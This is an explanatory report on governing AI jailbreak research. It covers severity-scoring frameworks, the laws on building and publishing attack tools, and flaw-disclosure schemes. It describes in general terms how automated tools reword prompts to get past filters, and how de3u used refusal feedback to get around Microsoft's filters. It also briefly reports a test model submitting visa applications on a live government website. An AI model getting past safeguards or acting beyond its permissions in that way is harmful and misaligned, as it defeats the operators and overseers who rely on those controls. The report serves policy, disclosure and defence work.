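CNAS had proposed its own four axes for judging severity on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is how widely a jailbreak works, from one prompt to several domains. Depth is how long it lasts, from a single exchange to a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, considering whether people could already get it. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS doesn't assign points or say how to combine the axes.

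Three of the CNAS axes roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability, but only CNAS includes depth and only Anthropic includes ease of weaponization. The two proposals can therefore rank the same jailbreak differently.

The same jailbreak can score very differently on Anthropic's scale and on the CNAS axes. For example, a hypothetical prompt that anyone can copy from a forum might get a chat model to answer forbidden questions about both hacking and biological weapons. The hacking answers are no better than what a free scanner provides, but the biological ones include information that is otherwise very hard to find. This prompt would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, because the scale covers only cyberattacks and the prompt adds nothing there. On the CNAS axes, it would be near the top for universality, unlocks and diffusion.

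Depth also affects severity. One jailbreak might get a single excellent answer about a network, while another keeps an agent working on a break-in for hours. CNAS would rank the second higher for depth. Anthropic's scale might reflect part of the difference under ease of weaponization, since it gives more points when the model does more of the work. But an expert attacker could value the two jailbreaks very differently even if their total scores were equal.

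The two proposals would probably produce similar severity ratings for the disputed Amazon finding without settling the argument. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, the capability gain was zero and the unlocks were minor. If the technique could open up Mythos's abilities, both would be high. Officials and the company would first have had to agree on which was true.

An older scoring system leaves out existing tools altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's security team, calculates a score out of 10:

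$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ the share of models affected, $R$ the share of test subjects to which someone can adapt the tactic, and $F$ the average fidelity of the output. A tactic that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. All else equal, the formula would give an answer about Log4Shell the same score today as in 2021, but it gives extra weight to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The two that the CERT Coordination Center described in 2025, one of which worked on eight vendors' services, would score higher as a result. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS has an axis for this.

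### What software scoring suggests

Anthropic's scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that this history should make people cautious about relying on a single score.

The main complaint about CVSS is that its scores measure how bad a flaw could be but leave out whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Specialists have since developed EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision framework that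 considers more of the circumstances.

Anthropic avoids some of this problem by including discoverability and ease of weaponization, which both affect how likely an attack is, but none of its axes measures whether attackers are using the jailbreak. Anthropic also scores the technique without considering what the jailbroken model is connected to. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same trick is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. A developer can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

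### Who decides the score?

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has asked academics, civil society and governments for comments. The consultation brings in other views, but most of the drafting partners share Anthropic's commercial interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project and acknowledges the bias.

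Self-grading matters most for capability gain, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment. In June Anthropic chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and reported the result. An outsider could also check capability gain more easily than the other judgements, since anyone with the code and Amazon's prompts can run GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 on them. Checking what a jailbreak might do on more difficult tasks is harder, because an assessor would want access to the unrestricted model.

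The draft includes no way to settle disagreements between a developer and a researcher or government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that companies dispute severity ratings would apply to CJS levels too. If the company shares its scores, a researcher could at least argue about a particular axis instead of the company's overall impression. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test new safeguards, but this doesn't give officials the final say on a score. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to assess reported jailbreaks.

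There is a reasonable case for letting the developer make the first assessment, since it knows its model best and may need to act within hours. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. An outside review could follow without delaying the response. Anthropic says that rules for the whole industry belong in regulation.

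Limiting the scale to cyberattacks is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. Starting with them is practical because assessors can test a claimed capability gain by running existing tools on the same software. They can't do this as easily or safely with instructions for a biological weapon. But governments worry about such weapons too, and a universal jailbreak works across subjects.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

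Anthropic called its scale an early draft. There is no sign that it has revised the scale under its own name or that other developers have adopted it. But in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the framework as a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards, so it too is limited to cyberattacks.

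The framework described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a rating from low to critical. The article calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that one was developed from the other.

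Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the other factors. This presumably stops a jailbreak with little capability gain from being rated highly just because it is famous, which would correct a weakness of simply adding the scores. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that companies should handle it under their usual policies.

The framework gives developers a shared vocabulary, but the Forum's members still grade their own products. The framework is also unfinished. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

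### What publishing does to a score

On either scale, researchers can make a jailbreak more severe by publishing it, even though the model is unchanged. Suppose that a group finds a jailbreak through weeks of expensive searching, and that it takes an expert to steer the model through each attack. The group then releases a program that lets a beginner do the same automatically. With invented scores, the Forum's four components might change like this:

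| Component | Jailbreak kept private | Automated tool published |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

The release causes the whole increase. If the group published only a description of the method, ease of discovery would rise, but ease of deployment might stay low until someone rebuilt the program. If the capability gain were zero, neither release would make the jailbreak severe. A group can therefore start by checking whether the jailbroken model does anything that existing tools can't, and spend less time on the other questions if it doesn't.

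For a release decision, how much the release would change a jailbreak's severity score matters more than the score itself. The papers on *ADVERSA* and *REPRO* justified their choices partly by noting that the strategies they used were already public. Anthropic's scale gives a public technique the full score for discoverability, which raises its severity, but publishing the technique again hardly changes that score. An automated tool built from public techniques can still raise the score for ease of weaponization, so the argument that the techniques are already public addresses only part of the release's effect.

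Both scales also rate individual jailbreaks, whereas an attack tool can produce new ones. FAR.AI's toolkit found a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $24. If FAR.AI published the toolkit, other jailbreaks would become easier to find, but the scales would not reflect this because jailbreaks that nobody has found yet have no score. A group could rate a sample of the jailbreaks its tool finds and use the most severe ones as a guide, but it would have to do this again whenever the target model changed.

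Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak's discoverability falls to 0 when a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, which is accurate as long as nobody else finds it. But because Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity, that researcher might wait longer for a fix than one who posts the same prompt online. Assessors could avoid this by using their power to raise the level. The Forum's version may avoid it too, since its low scores for ease of discovery depend on how much money, special access or computing equipment an attacker would need to find the jailbreak.

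## Is it legal to build, test and publish attack tools?

Writing an attack tool for research is usually legal, because the main laws on hacking tools apply only to people with a criminal purpose. Running the tool against another company's service without permission is riskier, and the law on it is less settled. Whether publishing the tool is legal may also depend on what the researchers expected strangers to do with it. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with viruses and stolen passwords in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to a program that only produces text.

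### Writing a tool

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, whose text opens the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Article 6 requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or otherwise make available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access to a computer, illegal interception, interference with data or serious interference with a system. The person must also intend the program to be used for one of these offences. Tools for other purposes, such as authorised testing, are exempt, and countries can opt out of most of the article.

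According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters debated at length whether to cover only programs designed exclusively for crime. They decided this would be too hard to prove in court. They also rejected covering every program and relying entirely on intent. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

The rewording tool might not easily pass this test, because its primary purpose is as debatable here as it is under Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that the university group wanted people to use the tool to commit computer offences, and a group that built it to test filters did not want that.

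British law has a similar offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which the *Police and Justice Act 2006* added. It is a crime to make or adapt an "article" intending that someone use it for unauthorised access or to impair a computer. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A group that writes the tool for research and keeps it on its own computers doesn't commit this offence, even if it knows that harassers would like to have it.

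EU member states must also punish people who intentionally produce or distribute tools for computer offences, under a directive quoted in the official notes on *Section 42* of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2015. As in the Convention, this applies only to people who act without right and intend someone to use the tools for such an offence. National wording can differ, so the group should check the law of its own country.

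### Is fooling a model a computer offence?

These laws don't exempt a program just because its output is text. The Convention's definition of computer data includes any information in a form a computer can process. An "article" in section 3A can be any program or electronic data, which would include the file of 5,000 reworded posts as well as the code. Legality depends mainly on whether using the tool on someone else's system would be an offence.

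Using the rewording tool probably wouldn't be illegal access under the Convention. Access means entering all or part of a computer system, and the Council of Europe explains that merely sending an email or a file to the system doesn't count. A reworded post is a message that the platform invites its users to send. The platform's software misclassifies the post and publishes it, but the sender never enters any part of the system closed to ordinary users.

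The tool doesn't delete or alter the platform's existing data either, but it could seriously hinder the system if it sent enough traffic. Trying 200 wordings for each of 5,000 posts, for example, would take a million queries. That might barely affect a large platform but could make a small forum unusable. The drafters had such effects in mind when they described sending data in a form, size or frequency that badly affects the owner's ability to use the system. The sender must also intend to hinder the system seriously, so an accidental overload wouldn't be enough.

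British law may be broader. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes a case in which someone made a computer record that information came from the wrong person. The court held that this impaired the reliability of the computer's data. A prosecutor could try to argue that a reworded post does something similar by making a classifier record abuse as harmless. This would stretch the ruling, which concerned a false record of who sent something, and classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them.

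A tool that only produces text can also fall under other laws. If a similar program reworded phishing emails to get past a spam filter, British prosecutors could use the Fraud Act, under which making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A. Threats and harassment may also be illegal, whatever software wrote them. The content of a text tool's messages may therefore create more legal risk than the method used to get them past the filter.

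Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A user who gets a chat model to answer a forbidden question through their own account has obtained unwanted text, but not access to anyone else's data. The case that access was illegal is much stronger when a prompt makes an AI agent open another customer's files or run commands on a company's server. A researcher who builds a tool to attack such agents is closer to what the Convention's drafters had in mind, even though the tool itself only writes text.

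### Running it against someone else's service

Testing the rewording tool is safest on a copy of the classifier that the group runs itself, because the group can then authorise the tests. The Convention's exception for authorised testing helps much less with another company's live service, because researchers usually lack a mandate to test it, a problem that Lent and colleagues identified.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. It is still unclear when breaking a company's rules makes access unauthorized. The July 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter from the security research project disclose.io, describes a pending appeal between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Amazon customers had given Perplexity's AI agent their login details, although Amazon forbids this. The court must decide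 whether the agent's access was illegal.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks the answer depends on whether the account protects something private. Earlier decisions by the same court treated a login as important when it guarded private information, such as messages. An Amazon shopping account mostly lets the company track its customers, so Kerr suggests that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's authorization. He accepts that existing law doesn't clearly settle the case.

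The decision could affect people who test chat models. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and sends hostile prompts has valid login details but is using the account in a way the company forbids. If the court lets a company withdraw authorization just by prohibiting a kind of use, such testing becomes riskier. If it follows Kerr's reasoning, the researcher has a better defence, at least when the jailbreak reveals no private data.

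Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy was still in effect in May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), but it doesn't bind courts, override state law or stop companies from suing. It also may not protect jailbreak researchers. DeepSeek told the CERT Coordination Center that a jailbreak was not an architectural vulnerability, and someone could argue on similar grounds that finding jailbreaks isn't security research.

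British law has a stricter intent requirement, which helps researchers. To convict someone of unauthorised access, a prosecutor must show that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and recklessness isn't enough. In a case about an employee, the House of Lords also held that the employer must have clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. By analogy, a vague rule against "misuse" would be weaker evidence against a researcher than an explicit ban on automated attacks.

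#### What the vendor's terms add

Even when testing isn't a crime, it can break the contract a user accepts when opening an account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against the makers of a tool for abusing its AI services, quotes the terms for its Azure OpenAI Service. Customers must not "work around any technical limitations" or use the service to generate prohibited content. But the same terms require them to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour. A customer testing whether a chatbot will write something forbidden may have to try to make it do so, which could violate those restrictions.

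Microsoft also looks for patterns in how often a customer's prompts and answers contain harmful material and how serious it is. An automated attack tool would produce such a pattern. Employees can read the flagged text, and Microsoft usually lets customers explain before suspending them, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. Some approved customers can turn off monitoring or change the filters, so a researcher planning a large test would do better to ask for this access first.

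The most likely penalty is losing an account, which may prevent a research group from finishing its study or checking whether the vendor has fixed the problem. This risk also affects which models get tested, as it did for the MLCommons benchmark.

### Publishing it

Under the Budapest Convention, making a program available includes putting it online, and the drafters also meant to cover collections of links that help people find such programs. Publishing is criminal only if the publisher intends someone to use the program to commit a computer offence. A university group that releases its tool so that platforms can test their filters doesn't have this intention, even if it expects some misuse.

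Section 3A of the British act is stricter. It also makes it an offence to supply an article while believing that it is "likely" to be used for a computer offence, whatever the supplier intends. This part of the law covers supplying but not making, so publishing a tool may be illegal even if writing it was legal.

The act doesn't define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to look at what the article does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether it went to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals or was posted openly". Prosecutors must prove belief, since a mere suspicion that someone might misuse the tool isn't enough. They should also consider these questions, here with answers for the rewording tool:

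| Question | Answer for the rewording tool |
|---|---|
| Did its makers develop it deliberately and solely for a computer offence? | No, they wanted to test filters |
| Do legitimate sellers offer it widely? | No, it is free research code |
| Do many people use it for legitimate purposes? | Not yet |
| Do many people have it installed? | Not yet |
| How did its use in the offence compare with its original purpose? | Depends on the case |

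The middle three questions count against a new research tool because hardly anyone has it yet, but they could favour an established program that is more dangerous. All five questions matter only if the expected misuse is a computer offence, and posting reworded abuse may not be one. The legal risk is greater for a tool that attacks agents with access to private files.

The rule also creates a problem for researchers who describe possible misuse in their ethics statements. If a group wrote that criminals would probably use its agent-attack tool to steal data, a prosecutor could present this as evidence that the group believed it. That shouldn't discourage the group from thinking about misuse. If it believes that such misuse is likely, it has a good legal and ethical reason to restrict the tool.

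The safeguards discussed earlier can therefore affect the legal position. Giving code only to people the group has checked is good evidence that it thought about who would use it. Requiring an educational email address is a weaker check than the vetted list in the guidance, but better than an open download. Publishing the finding without any code is safer still, since it supplies no program or attack text.

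British prosecutors seem to have had more obvious targets than researchers. The guidance describes a man who was sentenced to two years for several offences, including one under section 3A, after attacks meant to take the websites of two universities and a police force offline. Another offender was sentenced to 21 months for selling a program for such attacks and using it himself, in a scheme that involved 1.7 million attacks. Neither case resembles a university publishing code with a paper, but this doesn't guarantee that prosecutors would leave such a group alone.

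A group can't avoid foreign law by publishing at home. An English court can have jurisdiction over unauthorised access if the target was in England or the attack passed through a server there. In its American lawsuit, Microsoft argued that a Virginia court could hear claims against people abroad partly because they offered their software on a ".org" domain managed by a Virginia organisation. Export controls can also apply when a release crosses borders. The US government used them to restrict Fable 5.

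### What Microsoft's lawsuit rested on

Microsoft's lawsuit tests how a company might use existing law against the makers of a bypass tool. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed it on 19 December 2024 against ten people. In February 2025 Microsoft proposed an amended complaint that named four of the defendants. Microsoft's claims about their conduct are allegations, which the defendants may dispute.

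Microsoft alleged that the group stole API keys, which are strings of characters that identify a paying customer to a service. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024. The group used the keys with two programs. One, called de3u, let users request pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through a simple screen. The other passed the requests to Microsoft's computers in a form that looked like ordinary customer traffic. Users made thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

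De3u also had features similar to those of an attack tool. Microsoft's service sometimes rewrites a prompt before making the picture, and de3u tried to prevent this. It also told users when the service refused a prompt because of its content. Microsoft said this feedback, together with the stolen access, let the group work out how to get around the filters. Automated jailbreak tools rely on similar feedback.

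The complaint made seven claims. The last column of the table estimates what would remain if the defendants had used the same software with accounts they had paid for.

| Claim | Main basis | Without stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud (CFAA) | Access without authorization | Much weaker |
| Copyright: bypassing protections | Fake customer requests and bypassing the content filters | Only the argument about filters remains |
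| Copyright: distributing tools | Software designed mainly to bypass protections | Remains if a content filter counts as such a protection |
| Trademark | Images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source | Unchanged, but irrelevant to most text tools |
| Racketeering | Fraud with the stolen keys | Falls away |
| Trespass | Unauthorized use of Microsoft's computers | Much weaker |
| Interference with contracts | Using up services that customers had paid for | Falls away |

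Four of the seven claims therefore depended mostly on the stolen keys. Microsoft also sued three users who had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, because they had entered its systems without permission. A researcher who runs a jailbreak tool through a valid account is in a very different legal position.

The copyright claims are more worrying for researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and separately prohibits distributing tools designed mainly to bypass them. Microsoft argued that its software, including the content filters, is a copyrighted work, and that the defendants got around the filters to reach parts of the software otherwise closed to them. The defendants it accused of distributing tools included one whom it did not accuse of breaking into its computers under the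 CFAA.

A good objection to this argument is that a content filter controls which answers a customer receives, not whether the customer can use the software. Someone with a paid account already has access to the model, and a jailbreak changes the answer that person gets without giving access to any more of the program. If courts accepted Microsoft's theory, though, publishing a jailbreak tool could be illegal even if its makers never ran it against Microsoft.

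The possible damages are also large. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 per violation and alleged at least 2,500 violations under each of its two copyright claims, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. An automated tool can make 2,500 attempts in an afternoon. Defending such a case could ruin a university group financially even if it won.

The case has not settled whether copyright law protects a content filter. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a federal judge authorized Microsoft to seize a website in January 2025. Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that seizing the group's domains cut off the group's income. A court can order a seizure like this early in a case, without deciding the copyright question.

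Microsoft also had to decide whether to publish harmful material. According to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), it left the images and prompts out of its court filings to stop them from spreading. But the amended complaint gives the web addresses where the software was available. Microsoft presumably judged that the court needed to identify the tools but could understand the case without seeing what they produced.

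### Which researchers have protection?

The United States lets people apply every three years for exemptions from the DMCA's ban on bypassing protections. Applications for the current round, which can include security research, were due in August 2026. Researchers who study the trustworthiness of AI were still asking for an exemption specifically for their work. These exemptions cover bypassing a protection but not distributing tools, so even if the researchers get one, they could be allowed to test a model but not to publish the program used for the test.

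Britain has no legal defence for security researchers. In 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service added public-interest factors to its guidance for prosecutors, such as the harm to victims and whether the suspect wanted money. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) welcomed this but argued that only a change in the law would give researchers enough certainty. The campaign wants courts to consider the researcher's intent and competence, whether the work was proportionate and whether its benefits outweighed the harm.

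That change had still not happened by July 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then going through Parliament, concerns the security of important networks and does not reform the Computer Misuse Act. Researchers described a separate proposal for a legal defence as very narrow, because it would exclude bug-bounty work and developing proof-of-concept code. The defence would therefore do little for people who write attack tools.

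CyberUp says that Belgium, France, Germany, Malta, Portugal, Australia, Hong Kong and the United States have given security professionals legal protection. These protections differ in strength. The American one is mainly the Justice Department's charging policy, which a future administration could withdraw. A researcher in any of these countries would need to check whether the protection covers publishing a tool or only looking for and reporting flaws.

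Two other EU measures concern companies more than researchers, and neither protects a researcher who tests a service without permission. Since September 2026, manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This gives them a reason to set up a proper channel for receiving reports. In July the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for not fully adopting NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that supports national systems for disclosing flaws.

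For now, a company's written permission is often the best protection. Many companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Permission can also make the testing lawful, because access that the owner allows is authorized. But a company can't permit attacks on another company's systems, and its safe harbor covers only the research its rules describe. Some developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, so researchers can't assume that a safe harbor in those programmes covers jailbreak testing.

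The university group should therefore ask the platform for permission that covers what its tool does. The agreement would need to allow automated queries and posts that break the platform's content rules, and state how many queries the group may send and which accounts it may use. It should also say whether the group may publish its results and code, because permission to run the tool doesn't include permission to release it.

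## What governance has been proposed for attack research?

Most proposals cover how to report flaws and barely address tools that find flaws automatically. Researchers, a think tank and the AI companies' industry body have suggested how to protect people who test models, how to get their reports to every affected company, and who should decide when a finding becomes public. Some of these measures already exist in an early form. But the university group could follow nearly all of the proposed rules and still not know whether to publish its code.

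### Protection for people who test models

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Both would cover research on any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. The safe harbors companies offered at the time mostly covered ordinary security flaws.

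The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its tool plagiarised existing pictures. Most of the other cases are anonymous, and the paper draws on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this work, so it can't show how common suspensions were or how many researchers the risk put off.

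The company would still write the rules for testing, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their own policies at the time. Researchers accused of breaking the rules could defend their conduct in court, and those who lost an account could appeal through a process with published criteria. However, no company would have to make these promises, and no company can protect researchers from criminal charges.

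OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, but they found the new wording ambiguous. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought safe harbors might not clearly cover jailbreaks.

In return, researchers would have to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. This rule covers when to publish but not which artifacts to include. Longpre and colleagues had themselves noted that researchers didn't know whether to release findings, methods or prompts, and that some might share them only with a few personal contacts.

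### A standard report and a coordination center

Longpre and many of the same researchers next addressed what happens after someone finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes a standard flaw report, a disclosure programme at each developer, and a central body to connect them. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

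The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also measure how often relevant prompts produce it. An attack tool is well suited to this, since it can try thousands of prompts and count the failures.

Each developer would publish a disclosure policy, let people report flaws anonymously, and stay in contact with them while reproducing and fixing the flaws. An email address alone isn't enough for this. The policy should cover safety problems as well as security ones and protect researchers who follow it.

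The central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass reports to everyone who might have to act, such as developers, the sites that host models, companies that build products on them, and government agencies. The public would be told later, and for sensitive flaws the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel don't describe any power to order a fix, so the center's main means of pressure would presumably be the approaching publication date.

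Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (April 2025) reported that the team was planning a prototype website for the reports and talking to partners about piloting the center. The reporting system appeared in 2026 as FLARE-AI.

### From the FLARE-AI form to CERT/CC

The design of FLARE-AI began with an audit of 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. *FLARE-AI* found that only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether a flaw was already public or about to be, but only two of the forms included that question.

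The audit also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to their competitors, even when the competitors' models might share the flaw. The person who found the flaw therefore has to report it to each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

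Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people at AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage reporting, while the companies that would receive the reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Most of the organisations were North American or European, so the form may suit researchers elsewhere less well.

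The form has eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form refers the person to the proper authorities and accepts nothing more, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

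The reporter then identifies the affected system and gives contact details or stays anonymous. In later steps, the reporter describes what happened, how to reproduce it, whom it could harm and which policy it violates, and the form displays the relevant policies for the chosen system. Questions about an attacker's aims and resources appear only if malicious use is possible. At the end, the form produces a file that other organisations' software can read and lists suggested recipients. The reporter can choose among them or download the file without sending it.

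Researchers could report flaws to CERT/CC through VINCE, its online platform for coordinating disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Using this established process seems better than inventing a new one, since CERT/CC already works with many vendors.

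FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and invited people to file a first test report. The paper presents no measurements of whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can ignore the reports it receives.

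### A clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks

FLARE-AI passes on reports without assessing them, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also assess them. It would accept jailbreaks all year from outside researchers and users with verified identities, and grade them on a single scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a limited embargo.

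Once the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help researchers publish under their own names and pay them from a fund the companies provide. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the company took to fix them. Publishing these figures might have the most effect, because a company would find it harder to dispute a year of figures compiled the same way for all its competitors than one researcher's account of an ignored email.

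The clearinghouse would depend on companies choosing to take part, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave think its records could eventually support compulsory deadlines for fixes. They describe FLARE-AI as a first step towards the clearinghouse, but nobody has yet set up the full version with grading, bounties and statistics.

### A standing government process

CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks, so that officials would be better prepared for another dispute like the one over Fable 5. The agencies would receive a report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test these on other companies' models, assess the severity, inform the rest of the government and authorize public disclosure. They would also meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

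The government could then match its response to the severity, from asking for a patch to limiting access to verified users or, in the worst case, cutting off public access. It has already used export controls to cut off public access, so this is the only one of the schemes with an obvious means of enforcement. CNAS doesn't say whether independent researchers would need government authorization to publish or whether the rule would bind only officials. If researchers needed authorization, the government would in effect be reviewing university groups' papers.

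No such process for jailbreaks seems to exist yet, but the US government has begun to build related ones. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects the administration's new reporting demands to Anthropic's disclosures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the procedure. This covers companies' reports about their own systems, but not researchers' reports of jailbreaks.

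Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, is separate from these proposals. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, and discloses them through VINCE. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself, so it's unclear whether Gold Eagle would cover one.

Gold Eagle's early problems are relevant to anyone planning a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reported at the launch that Gold Eagle could coordinate repairs but not order them, and that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises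 were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Sharing among the companies

The Frontier Model Forum has the most advanced of these schemes. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists jailbreaks as an example of a weakness. The Forum had already tried briefing researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

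Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *Progress Update*, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies too. The update says the exchange has improved safety but gives no figures. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the agreement.

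The agreement's membership is a serious limit. In testimony to Congress in June, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement therefore left out SpaceXAI, the developer that most needed other companies' knowledge of jailbreaks. FAR.AI had found SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 the cheapest model to break.

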